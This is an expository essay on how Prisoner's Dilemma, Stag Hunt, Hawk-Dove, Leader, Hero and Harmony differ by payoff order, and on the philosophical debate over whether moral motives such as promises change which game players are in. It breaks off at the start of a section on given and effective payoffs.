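# When a Prisoner's Dilemma Is Modelled as Hawk-Dove, Stag Hunt or Leader, and What Happens to Cooperation

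## Four payoffs and the games their order defines

In game theory, a two-by-two game models an encounter in which two parties each choose one of two moves without knowing the other's choice. Their moves together determine the outcome, and each party ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. The most famous two-by-two game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950, and that Albert Tucker supplied the story people now know it by. In that story, police hold two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent,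 both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

Other rankings of the payoffs have their own stories. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove.

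Which game fits a real situation isn't always obvious. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) uses the example of a shared pasture, where each herder can limit their herd or add animals. If an overgrazed pasture still gives each herder more milk and meat than holding back alone would, the herders are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If overgrazing by everyone ruins the pasture, Chicken is the better model, because holding back alone is still better than ruin. If careful joint management would give every herder the best result available, they face a Stag Hunt. The herders have the same two moves in all three cases, but they rank the outcomes differently, and this changes the prospects for cooperation.

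### The matrix, and what counts as a solution

Four letters are enough to write down all these games. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **Defect** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect alone, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. The names suit the prisoners and get steadily less apt in the other games, but the letters have stuck. The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same four payoffs. To begin with, only their order matters, so the ranks 4 (best) to 1 (worst) can stand in for them. The Prisoner's Dilemma has T > R > P > S:

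| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting brings 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Because defecting does better whatever the other player does, it strictly dominates cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know his own payoffs. In most of the games below, by contrast, the sensible move depends on a guess about what the other player will do.

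A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The only one here is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperation drops from 2 to 1. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for both players. Mutual defection is also the only outcome here that is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation would give each player 3 instead of 2.

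Now exchange the two top ranks, so that R is 4 and T is 3. This is the Stag Hunt:

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither move dominates. Hunting stag is the better reply to a stag hunter, and hunting hare is the better reply to a hare hunter, which makes both matching outcomes equilibria. Both players prefer the stag, but a player who doubts the other has a reason to go for the hare. (Some versions put P above T, for hunters who catch more hares side by side than alone. The two equilibria survive the change.)

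In a Stag Hunt, how much doubt it takes to make defection the better move depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. If the other player is equally likely to make either move, cooperating yields the average of R and S, and defecting the average of T and P. Game theorists call the equilibrium whose move does better on this test risk-dominant, so defection is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S. With the ranks above, both sums are 5 and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, but actual payoffs can favour either one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone yields 0. At even odds, a hunter expects 2 from the stag and a sure 3 from the hare. Hunting stag is better only if the other hunter is more than three-quarters likely to do the same. If a hare were worth 1, the game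 would still be a Stag Hunt, but a chance above one quarter would be enough, and cooperation would be risk-dominant.

*Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) describes defection in the Stag Hunt as risk-dominant "when trust is low", which confuses risk dominance with trust. The payoffs alone determine which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Trust is a player's estimate of what the other will do, and it can be high or low when the payoffs are the same.

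Hawk-Dove keeps T on top and puts mutual defection at the bottom:

| Hawk-Dove | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The game has two "pure" equilibria, meaning ones in which each player makes a definite move. In both, one player defects and gets 4 while the other cooperates and gets 2. Neither player can tell from the matrix which of them should defect.

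There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. To find it, let c be the chance that the other player cooperates. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) gives the condition under which cooperating pays more:

cR + (1 − c)S > cT + (1 − c)P

A player has no reason to stop mixing cooperation and defection when both moves have the same expected payoff. This happens when c = (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]. If we treat the ranks in Hawk-Dove as amounts, S − P and T − R are both 1, so c is one half. Each player then cooperates half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each player averages 2.5. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 3, but it isn't stable because either could get 4 by defecting.

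### Two comparisons sort the games

A player can only choose between T and R, when the other player cooperates, or between P and S, when the other defects. Choosing between R and P, or between R and S, would require changing the other player's move. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) makes the general point that the number and type of equilibria in a two-by-two game depend on the payoffs that each player compares in this way. For symmetric games, this leaves two yes-or-no tests, whether T exceeds R and whether P exceeds S, and four combinations of answers.

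| | P > S: defect against a defector | S > P: cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **T > R: defect against a cooperator** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hawk-Dove, Leader, Hero |
| **R > T: cooperate with a cooperator** | Stag Hunt | Harmony |

In Harmony, cooperation is the better reply to either move, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Authors differ over which orderings to call Harmony. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* uses the name only for R > S > T > P, and Bruns calls R > T > S > P "Concord". *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* uses it for every game in which cooperation is the better reply to either move. This broader definition is more useful here because players have the same reason to cooperate in all of these games.

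Comparisons between payoffs that no player can switch between alone still matter, because they determine how good the equilibria are for the players. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires R > P as well as T > R and P > S. Reversing only the comparison between R and P gives Deadlock, T > P > R > S, in which both players defect and both prefer that outcome to mutual cooperation.

R against S does similar work in the top right corner of the table. Start from Hawk-Dove and let the value of mutual cooperation fall, or the value of giving way rise, until S passes R. The order is now T > S > R > P, and the game is Leader:

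| Leader | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |

Two people at a narrow doorway, each waiting for the other, are in roughly this position. Both gain if exactly one goes first, and the one who goes first gains more. If both go, they collide. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* traces the same path from Chicken to Leader and continues to Hero, which results when S also rises above T, giving S > T > R > P. In Hero, both players still gain if exactly one departs from mutual cooperation, but the one who keeps cooperating gains more.

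The two tests give the same results in Hawk-Dove, Leader and Hero, so all three have the same pure equilibria, with one player defecting and the other cooperating. But mutual cooperation means something different in each. In Leader, S − P and T − R are both 2, so in the mixed equilibrium each player again cooperates half the time and averages 2.5, which here is more than the 2 each gets from mutual cooperation. Players who managed to take turns going first would average 3.5.

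The reversal follows from the order of the payoffs, whatever their exact values. In the mixed equilibrium a player expects cR + (1 − c)S, which is less than R in Hawk-Dove, where S is below R, and more than R in Leader and Hero, where S is above R. Two Hawk-Dove players would therefore do better by both cooperating than by randomising at the mixed equilibrium, while two Leader players would do worse. Urging both sides to cooperate is good if fragile advice in Hawk-Dove and poor advice in Leader.

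| Game | T | R | P | S | Pure equilibria | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | both defect | never an equilibrium, though both prefer it to the one there is |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect | one of two equilibria, and the better one |
| Hawk-Dove | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | one defects | unstable, but better than the mixed equilibrium |
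| Leader | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | one defects | worse for both than one player departing |
| Hero | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | one defects | worse for both than one player departing |
| Harmony | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | both cooperate | the only equilibrium |

### Seventy-eight games and four archetypes

These six games are a small part of a larger family. If each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, each has 24 possible rankings, which gives 576 matrices. Many of these are the same game with the rows, columns or players exchanged. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer removed the duplicates in 1966 and found 78 distinct games, 12 of them symmetric. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (Avrashi, Givon and Fischer, 2025) extends the taxonomy to include games with ties, for a total of 726.

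Rapoport and Guyer sorted their 78 games by "natural outcome". As Avrashi, Givon and Fischer describe the procedure, if both players have dominant moves, they make them. If only one player has a dominant move, that player makes it and the other chooses the best reply. If neither has one but only one outcome is Pareto efficient, that is the natural outcome. Otherwise, each player takes the maximin move, the one whose worst result is least bad. The natural outcome and its stability determine which of ten categories the game belongs to. The Prisoner's Dilemma has its own category because it is the only one of the 78 games with a strongly stable natural outcome that is not Pareto efficient.

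In Hawk-Dove, Leader and Hero, the procedure continues to its maximin step. Defecting risks the worst payoff, 1, so both players cooperate. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because each player would gain by defecting while the other cooperates. In *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, Rapoport (1967) named the games after the player who defects first.

| Game | Natural outcome | One player shifts alone (shifter, other) | Both shift | The shifter is |
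|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | an exploiter |
| Leader | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | a leader |
| Hero | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | a hero |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | a martyr |

The exploiter gains at the other's expense. The leader makes both players better off and takes the larger share, while the hero makes both better off and takes the smaller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the natural outcome is mutual defection, so a player who shifts alone becomes the only cooperator and loses while the other gains. If both shift, both gain. The word "defect" carries no fixed moral meaning in these games, because defecting alone harms the other player in Hawk-Dove but helps them in Leader. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* mislabels the hero as the player who cooperates with a non-cooperator, though in Hero that player gets the larger payoff, 4.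 Bruns uses "Battle of the Sexes", named after a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where, for Leader, while *How individuals learn to take turns* lists the two as separate archetypes.

Rapoport set the other eight symmetric games aside as trivial, on the ground that both players rank the same outcome first. That is true of only six of them. In the other two, Deadlock and a close relative of it, dominant moves take both players to their second-best outcome, and no other outcome would be better for both. More important for what follows, the eight include the Stag Hunt. Its players agree about the best outcome but may still fail to reach it, because they may not trust each other to go for it. A large part of the later literature on cooperation is about this problem.

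### Neighbouring games

A list of 78 games is no help in seeing how one turns into another. Goforth and Robinson arranged them in a "periodic table" in which games sit next to each other if exchanging two adjacent ranks converts one into the other, and Bruns used the table to look for routes out of social dilemmas. For the symmetric games, with both players' ranks changing together, the steps are short:

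| From | Exchange | To |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | P with S | Hawk-Dove |
| Hawk-Dove | R with S | Leader |
| Leader | T with S | Hero |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T with R | Stag Hunt |
| Stag Hunt | P with S | Harmony |
| Hawk-Dove | T with R | Harmony |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | R with P | Deadlock |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one exchange away from the Stag Hunt and from Hawk-Dove, and two from Leader. Hawk-Dove is only one exchange from Harmony, which leads Bruns to suggest that it may be the easier dilemma to solve. But counting exchanges shows only how many rankings must be reversed, not how hard it is to reverse them. Exchanging T and R could take a token fine in one setting and a police force in another. *The phase space of symmetric 2x2 games* (Falmagne, 2026) solves part of this problem by drawing all twelve symmetric classes in a single plane of real-valued payoffs, which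 shows how far a game lies from each border as well as which borders it has.

A Prisoner's Dilemma that has become another game can also change back. For example, if a group turns it into a Stag Hunt by punishing defectors and enforcement then lapses, the game can become a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

Suppose only one player's ranking changes, so that Ann has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Ben those of Hawk-Dove. Defection is still dominant for Ann. Ben ranks mutual defection last, so he does best to cooperate with a defector. The result is 4 for Ann and 2 for Ben. Bruns calls this game Called Bluff and points out that Ann, who already has her best outcome, has no reason to want further change, so the pair may stay halfway between the two games. If Ben instead has the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, he would cooperate with a cooperator, but Ann still defects whatever he does. Ben can foresee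 this, so both defect. Ben's more cooperative ranking gets him exploited in the first case and makes no difference in the second. A claim that a conflict "is really" a Stag Hunt or a Hawk-Dove game therefore has to hold for both sides, but people who make such claims often argue from the payoffs of only one.

### When taking turns beats cooperating

The order of the payoffs determines the pure equilibria, but it doesn't always determine whether mutual cooperation is the best that two players can do together. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 8, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. The payoffs are in the usual order, so defection dominates. Yet two players who took turns defecting would average 4.5 each, more than the 3 they get from cooperating every time. Even without coordinating, each would expect 3.5 if both chose their moves by tossing a private coin.

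To rule out such cases, many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) imposes it on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hawk-Dove and the Stag Hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels a version that permits equality RCA, after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it. It also calls a Prisoner's Dilemma "pure" if no mixture of moves is better for both players than mutual cooperation. In a symmetric game, these two conditions are equivalent. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, include the condition in a narrow definition of a social dilemma and observe that most discussion is looser.

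Whether the condition 2R > T + S belongs in the definition depends on how the game is used. In a single play it changes nothing, since defection dominates either way. In repeated play it determines what the players should aim for. Without it, two sensible partners would take turns defecting rather than both keep cooperating. The condition requires more than a ranking of the payoffs, because it averages them. It doesn't require comparing one person's payoff with another's, because a player who takes turns gets his own T in one round and his own S in the next.

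Whether 2R exceeds T + S depends on the exact payoffs only in some games. In the Stag Hunt, R is above both T and S, so mutual cooperation always yields more than taking turns. In Leader and Hero, R is below both, so mutual cooperation always yields less. *How individuals learn to take turns* therefore predicts simultaneous cooperation in a Stag Hunt that players repeat often enough, while in Chicken (Hawk-Dove) and the Prisoner's Dilemma either form of cooperation is possible, depending on the payoffs. In Hawk-Dove with the ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 as payoffs, the two forms yield the same, since twice 3 equals 4 plus 2.

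The average of T and S also gives another way to tell the games apart, by splitting each game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they are opposed. A player who defects on a cooperator gains T − R. This equals the change in the pair's average payoff, (T + S)/2 − R, plus half the gap between the two players' payoffs, (T − S)/2. The gain from defecting on a defector, P − S, splits in the same way into P − (T + S)/2 and the same half-gap. The split requires both players' payoffs to be on one scale. With the ranks as amounts, the parts are as follows.

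| Game | Shared interest, against a cooperator | Shared interest, against a defector | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Stag Hunt | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Hawk-Dove | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Leader | +1.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Hero | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

A positive number indicates an incentive to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shared interest favours cooperation whatever the other player does, but rivalry always outweighs it. Shared interest outweighs rivalry in the Stag Hunt if the other player cooperates, and in Hawk-Dove if the other player defects. In Leader, shared interest and rivalry both favour defecting against a cooperator, so the players disagree only over who gets to defect. In Hero, they disagree over who has to defect.

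### What a reframing can change

People who say a Prisoner's Dilemma "becomes" a Stag Hunt may mean any of four changes, and much of the disagreement in later sections comes from confusing them.

Modelling a Prisoner's Dilemma as another game may mean that the payoffs have changed. The given payoffs are material results, such as money, years in prison or offspring. The effective payoffs include everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. A change in either can turn one game into another. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. A fine of 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator lowers T to 2.5, below R, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If the fine applies to every defection, including mutual defection, P also falls below S, to 0.5. The game is then Harmony, in which players no longer need to trust each other to cooperate.

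Or they may mean that the players have different strategies to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between P and R. The original four payoffs are unchanged, but defection no longer dominates because the best reply to a defector is now to stay out. Repeating the game also adds strategies, because a player can then make each move depend on earlier ones.

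Players' beliefs can change while the payoffs and strategies stay the same. Each player has a subjective game, meaning the moves and payoffs they believe both sides have, and it may be mistaken. Bruns cites work by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad on climate negotiations, in which the game governments are playing depends mostly on how serious the risk is judged to be. New research can change that judgment without changing the climate itself. A belief about the other player's payoffs differs from a belief about their next move. In a Stag Hunt, a hunter who becomes confident enough that the other will hunt stag should switch from hare to stag, but the game has not changed. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player the higher payoff however confident they are that the other will cooperate.

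Sometimes only the presentation of a game changes. Renaming the moves, swapping the rows, or telling the story about herders instead of prisoners leaves the game and its equilibria the same in game theory. Bruns concedes in a note that the way payoffs are presented may well influence what people do in practice. If it does, either the new presentation has changed what the players want, believe or think they can do, or the players are not choosing the way the theory assumes.

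## The view that a true Prisoner's Dilemma cannot become another game

Many game theorists deny that a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into a Stag Hunt or any other game. In their view, the payoffs in a matrix already record everything that motivates a player, including money, fear of prison, loyalty and guilt. A player who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator has R above T, and so was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Redrawing the matrix as a Stag Hunt, they argue, only corrects a mistake in the original model. The economist Ken Binmore (2015) defends this position in *Why all the fuss?*, where he calls the analysis of the game trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a deep need to deny the obvious.

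If the interaction changes, orthodox theorists will write down a new game. But they don't accept that someone can keep the old payoff matrix and find a reason to cooperate in it.

### Reading payoffs off choices

Binmore bases his argument on revealed preference, a theory the economist Paul Samuelson developed to describe people's choices without guessing at what goes on in their heads. In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, Binmore stresses that orthodox economists assume only that people choose consistently, not that they are selfish. A consistent chooser behaves as though maximising something, which economists call utility. They infer a person's utility function from her choices in some situations and use it to predict her choices in others.

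Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, reconstructs Binmore's argument for defection. Suppose Adam and Eve must each cooperate or defect. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve was going to cooperate, the theorist writes a larger number for T than for R. If he would also defect knowing that Eve was going to defect, the theorist writes a larger number for P than for S. Since Adam would defect in both cases, Binmore concludes that a consistent Adam will also defect when he has to guess Eve's move.

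On this view, defection has the higher payoff because Adam would choose it, which reverses the usual explanation of why he defects. If he cooperates after all, and is consistent, then at least one of the payoffs was wrong and the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden for a further point, that a "problem of cooperation" in this game would have no solution. A solution would have to be an equilibrium, and the only one is mutual defection. Fines and friendships may well get people to cooperate, but they do it by changing the payoffs or the available moves, and then the players have solved a problem in some other game. (Binmore also rejects the argument that a player should cooperate because a like-minded partner will do the same.)

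Lehtinen agrees that Adam should defect but thinks revealed preference is the wrong way to show it. Adam doesn't know Eve's move in the game, so he chooses between two gambles and never makes the two choices that supposedly define his payoffs. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Eve cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2p + 2, for defecting and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, for cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is.

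This argument assumes that the payoffs cover all of Adam's motives and that he maximises their expected value. Lehtinen treats the second assumption as a choice of method rather than a truth by definition. On this view, cooperating in a real Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational but possible. This claim is weaker than Binmore's and much easier to defend.

### A promise between prisoners

Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, puts numbers on the prisoners' story, with sentences of one, five and ten years. Suppose Nora and Luis promised each other before their arrest that neither would talk, and each feels bound by the promise. Counting only years in prison, their matrix is this:

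| Years only | Silent | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with silence as cooperation. Now suppose that each of them would find breaking the promise as bad as two more years in prison, whatever the other does. Every confession then costs 2 more:

| Promise counted | Silent | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −1, −1 | −10, −2 |
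| **Confess** | −2, −10 | −7, −7 |

R is now above T, and P is still above S, so the game is a Stag Hunt. Silence is the better choice only for a player who is more than three-quarters sure that the other will stay silent.

The orthodox theorist accepts the second matrix. The first gives Nora and Luis's prison terms accurately, and it would be the right game if they cared about nothing else. If they both stay silent, they have reached the better equilibrium of a Stag Hunt, so their silence is not cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

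Which game the prisoners are in depends on how much they mind breaking their promise, not just on whether they made one. If they mind it less than an extra year in prison, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a rational pair will both confess. If they mind it more than one extra year but less than five, it is a Stag Hunt. If they mind it more than five, it is Harmony, and each stays silent even if sure that the other will confess.

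Brown (2011), in *Intersubjectivity, The Theory of Moral Sentiments and the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, does a similar calculation for the economist Robert Frank's proposal that guilt explains cooperation. Subtracting 2 from each payoff for defecting in the 4, 3, 2, 1 game makes cooperation dominant. Brown wants to show that cooperation can be rational, but concedes Binmore's point that this method doesn't show it, because the game with guilt included is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

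### Can the theory be wrong about anyone?

If the theorist's only evidence that the promise is worth two years is that Nora stayed silent, the matrix doesn't explain her choice, because the theorist would have written a different matrix if she had confessed. A theory that can fit any choice by changing the payoffs doesn't rule out any behaviour. Binmore himself has made the same complaint about backward induction, the method of solving a game by reasoning from its last move to its first. Lehtinen quotes him as objecting that any behaviour is compatible with it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event".

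The natural reply, which Binmore (2006) gives in *Why do people cooperate?*, is that fitting a utility function to what people have done is an empty exercise unless the function also predicts what they will do in new situations. Nora's utility function could be tested this way. In a separate case, the theorist could offer her a shorter sentence for breaking a similar promise to someone who has already kept his side of it. If she refuses when breaking the promise would save her one year but accepts when it would save her three, keeping it is worth between one and three years to her. The theorist can then predict what she will do with Luis, and the prediction might be wrong.

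So the theory can have content, but theorists seldom do the work needed to provide it. Lehtinen notes that they usually postulate the payoffs, and that Binmore, in an earlier book, assumes that someone has already established the players' preferences. Van Basshuysen (2017), in *Book review*, reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman considers matching real situations to games a central worry for game theory that deserves more work.

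Binmore's demand for prediction also limits his own argument. He reports that somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In public goods games, which are many-player relatives of it, about 90 percent end up contributing nothing after repeated play against new opponents. A utility function fitted to the first round would predict the last round badly. Binmore concludes that it isn't useful to model beginners as maximising anything. He thinks they are following social norms from everyday life. But then we can't infer payoffs from their cooperation, so we can't infer that they were in a different game. The claim that a cooperator was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore holds only for people whose choices are consistent enough to have payoffs.

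### Choosing and preferring

Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, rejects the idea that behaviour can define preferences. He takes preferences to be "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain what people choose. In his example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates but cannot choose between those outcomes and the ones in which the other defects. A theorist who saw only choices made within the game couldn't distinguish it from Deadlock, where both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

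The theorist can look at choices outside the game, for instance by offering Nora one year in prison or five. This works for prison terms but not for everything people care about. Lehtinen retells Hausman's example of Darcy, who can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth but not whether she accepts. Similarly, nobody can offer Nora the option "Luis keeps his promise", because that is up to Luis.

I think these objections sink the claim that choices define payoffs.

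They do not change the verdict on the Prisoner's Dilemma, though. Hausman's evaluations are total, so they already include Nora's feeling about the promise, and he too would say she is playing a different game.

Amartya Sen's objection goes further. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he describes "commitment" as knowingly choosing an act that leaves one worse off than an available alternative. Nora might keep her word out of commitment, without expecting to feel better for it. Binmore, as Lehtinen reports, answers that commitment belongs in the payoffs, like sympathy. Sen and Binmore can both be right if their payoffs measure different things. Nora cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoffs measure her welfare, but she is in a Stag Hunt if they rank outcomes by everything that motivates her. Binmore's usage is better for predicting what she will do, but it hides the conflict that interests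 Sen, between what is good for her and what she feels bound to do.

Amadae makes the harsher charge that game theorists don't accept promising, commitment or fair play as valid motives at all. This is mistaken as a criticism of Binmore's definition, since he would count any of them. It is a fairer criticism of the common practice of filling a matrix with prison terms and concluding that rational people confess. It also reflects a real difficulty, which is that payoffs belong to outcomes, whereas a promise restricts what a person may do regardless of the outcome. To count the promise, the theorist has to treat "a year in prison, having kept my word" as a different outcome from "a year in prison".

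### How finely to describe an outcome

If theorists may redescribe outcomes like this, it is hard to see where they should stop. In another of Sen's examples, a guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple when there is one in the bowl, but the same apple to nothing when there are two. A theorist can restore consistency by distinguishing "taking the last apple" from "taking an apple and leaving one". But with enough such distinctions, no two occasions offer the same outcomes, so no pattern of choice is inconsistent. This is a serious problem for revealed preference, because consistency is the only condition it places on people's choices.

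In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple can count as a different outcome because good manners are a reason to care about it. Having broken a promise can also count, since a reasonable person can mind it. The colour of the cell in which Nora makes her decision presumably gives her no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

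The drawback of Broome's rule is that the theorist must judge which preferences are reasonable, and economists adopted revealed preference partly to avoid such judgments. The rule also doesn't specify how much weight the promise has, and in Nora's case that weight determines which of three games she is playing. Still, the orthodox position needs some limit of this kind. Without one, a theorist could claim that any cooperator was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no further choice she made could count against the claim.

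### Gauthier's use of the game

If moral motives belong in the payoffs, it is unclear what anyone could learn about morality from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosopher David Gauthier thought there was a great deal to learn. Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, distinguishes two roles the game plays in Gauthier's work. In "Morality and Advantage" (1967), it models how morality can have two seemingly contradictory properties: everyone gains if everyone is moral, yet moral acts can leave the people who perform them worse off. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), it is a problem for the view that moral behaviour is individually rational.

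The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Gauthier's interest to a property that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas have. In these games, each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as he loses by his own. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player gains 2 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating himself, so both are better off if both cooperate.

Kuhn notes that leading game theorists later disputed whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is an appropriate tool for moral theory. Their objection applies most strongly to Gauthier's 1986 book, where he defends a disposition to cooperate with people who are likely to cooperate too. If acquiring this disposition changes a person's preferences, he is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it doesn't, he acts against his preferences when he cooperates, and Binmore will call him irrational.

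In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gauthier (2015) accepts that defecting maximises a player's expected utility whatever the other does, but denies that this makes it rational, since both players would expect more utility if they both cooperated. He disputes the theory of rationality and leaves the matrix unchanged, so Binmore can't object that he has changed the game.

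Van Basshuysen argues that Gauthier's theory fails in other games. Under the theory, players should choose a Pareto-efficient equilibrium if there is one, and otherwise an outcome that is better for both than any equilibrium. In one Hawk-Dove game, two drivers get 0 each if both swerve, but if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The outcomes in which only one swerves are Pareto-efficient equilibria, so the theory favours them over both swerving, which hardly fits the spirit of cooperation. The theory also requires a single answer, but the drivers' positions are identical, so the game gives no basis for choosing which of them should swerve. Van Basshuysen allows that some other theory might consistently recommend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

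Kuhn instead outlines a way to develop the 1967 paper's insights that he believes avoids the game theorists' attack. The earlier paper is certainly easier to defend, because using the game to show what each person gives up by being moral, and what they all gain, doesn't require anyone to cooperate rationally in it. The payoffs can stand for personal advantage, with moral motives deliberately left out, as long as nobody treats the matrix as a prediction of what moral people will do.

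## The view that concern for others changes the game

Economists and psychologists who study concern for others often write two matrices for one interaction, one with the given payoffs and one with the effective payoffs. The first can be a Prisoner's Dilemma while the second is a Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove or Leader. Binmore could accept this as long as the effective payoffs determine whether the game is called a Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping both matrices is still useful because it lets a theorist work out how much concern it takes to change the game, and which game results.

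### Sen's assurance problem

Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, used two many-player games to discuss how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains how they differ. In the "isolation paradox", a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In the "assurance problem", each player does best by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, and by defecting otherwise.

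The two-player assurance problem is the Stag Hunt. Cooperation is much more fragile with thousands of players, because a player who expects even one defector has a reason to defect too.

Sen returned to the two-player case in "Choice, Orderings and Morality" (1974). According to Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sen suggested that a moral person would have one of two rankings in place of the self-interested one:

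| Ranking | Best to worst | Game if both players have it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | T, R, P, S | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Assurance | R, T, P, S | Stag Hunt |
| Other-regarding | R, S, T, P | Harmony |

Sen's more unusual claim was that people can benefit from acting on a moral ranking they don't have. If two self-interested players act as if they had one, they both cooperate and get R instead of P, which is better by the ranking they actually have. Sen concluded that people should bring each other up to have moral rankings, or at least to act as if they did.

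The Assurance ranking may not be enough to produce cooperation. Sen thought two players would have the assurance they needed if they knew each other's rankings and knew each other to be rational. Macintosh replies that if neither can see the other's move, wanting mutual cooperation most doesn't give either player a reason to cooperate. Macintosh is right, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the moves are visible, one player can cooperate first, and the other will then want to cooperate too.

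Hammond looks at feelings that might turn an isolation problem into an assurance problem in a large population. One is a "warm glow" from doing one's part, which makes a cooperator value the outcome as if more people were cooperating than are. If 20 percent cooperate, a cooperator might feel as if 60 percent did. But in Hammond's formula this bonus shrinks as cooperation spreads, and it vanishes when everyone cooperates. A person with this feeling may cooperate when few others do and still defect when all the others cooperate. The result is closer to a many-player Hawk-Dove game than to the assurance problem Hammond was aiming for.

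### From given to effective payoffs
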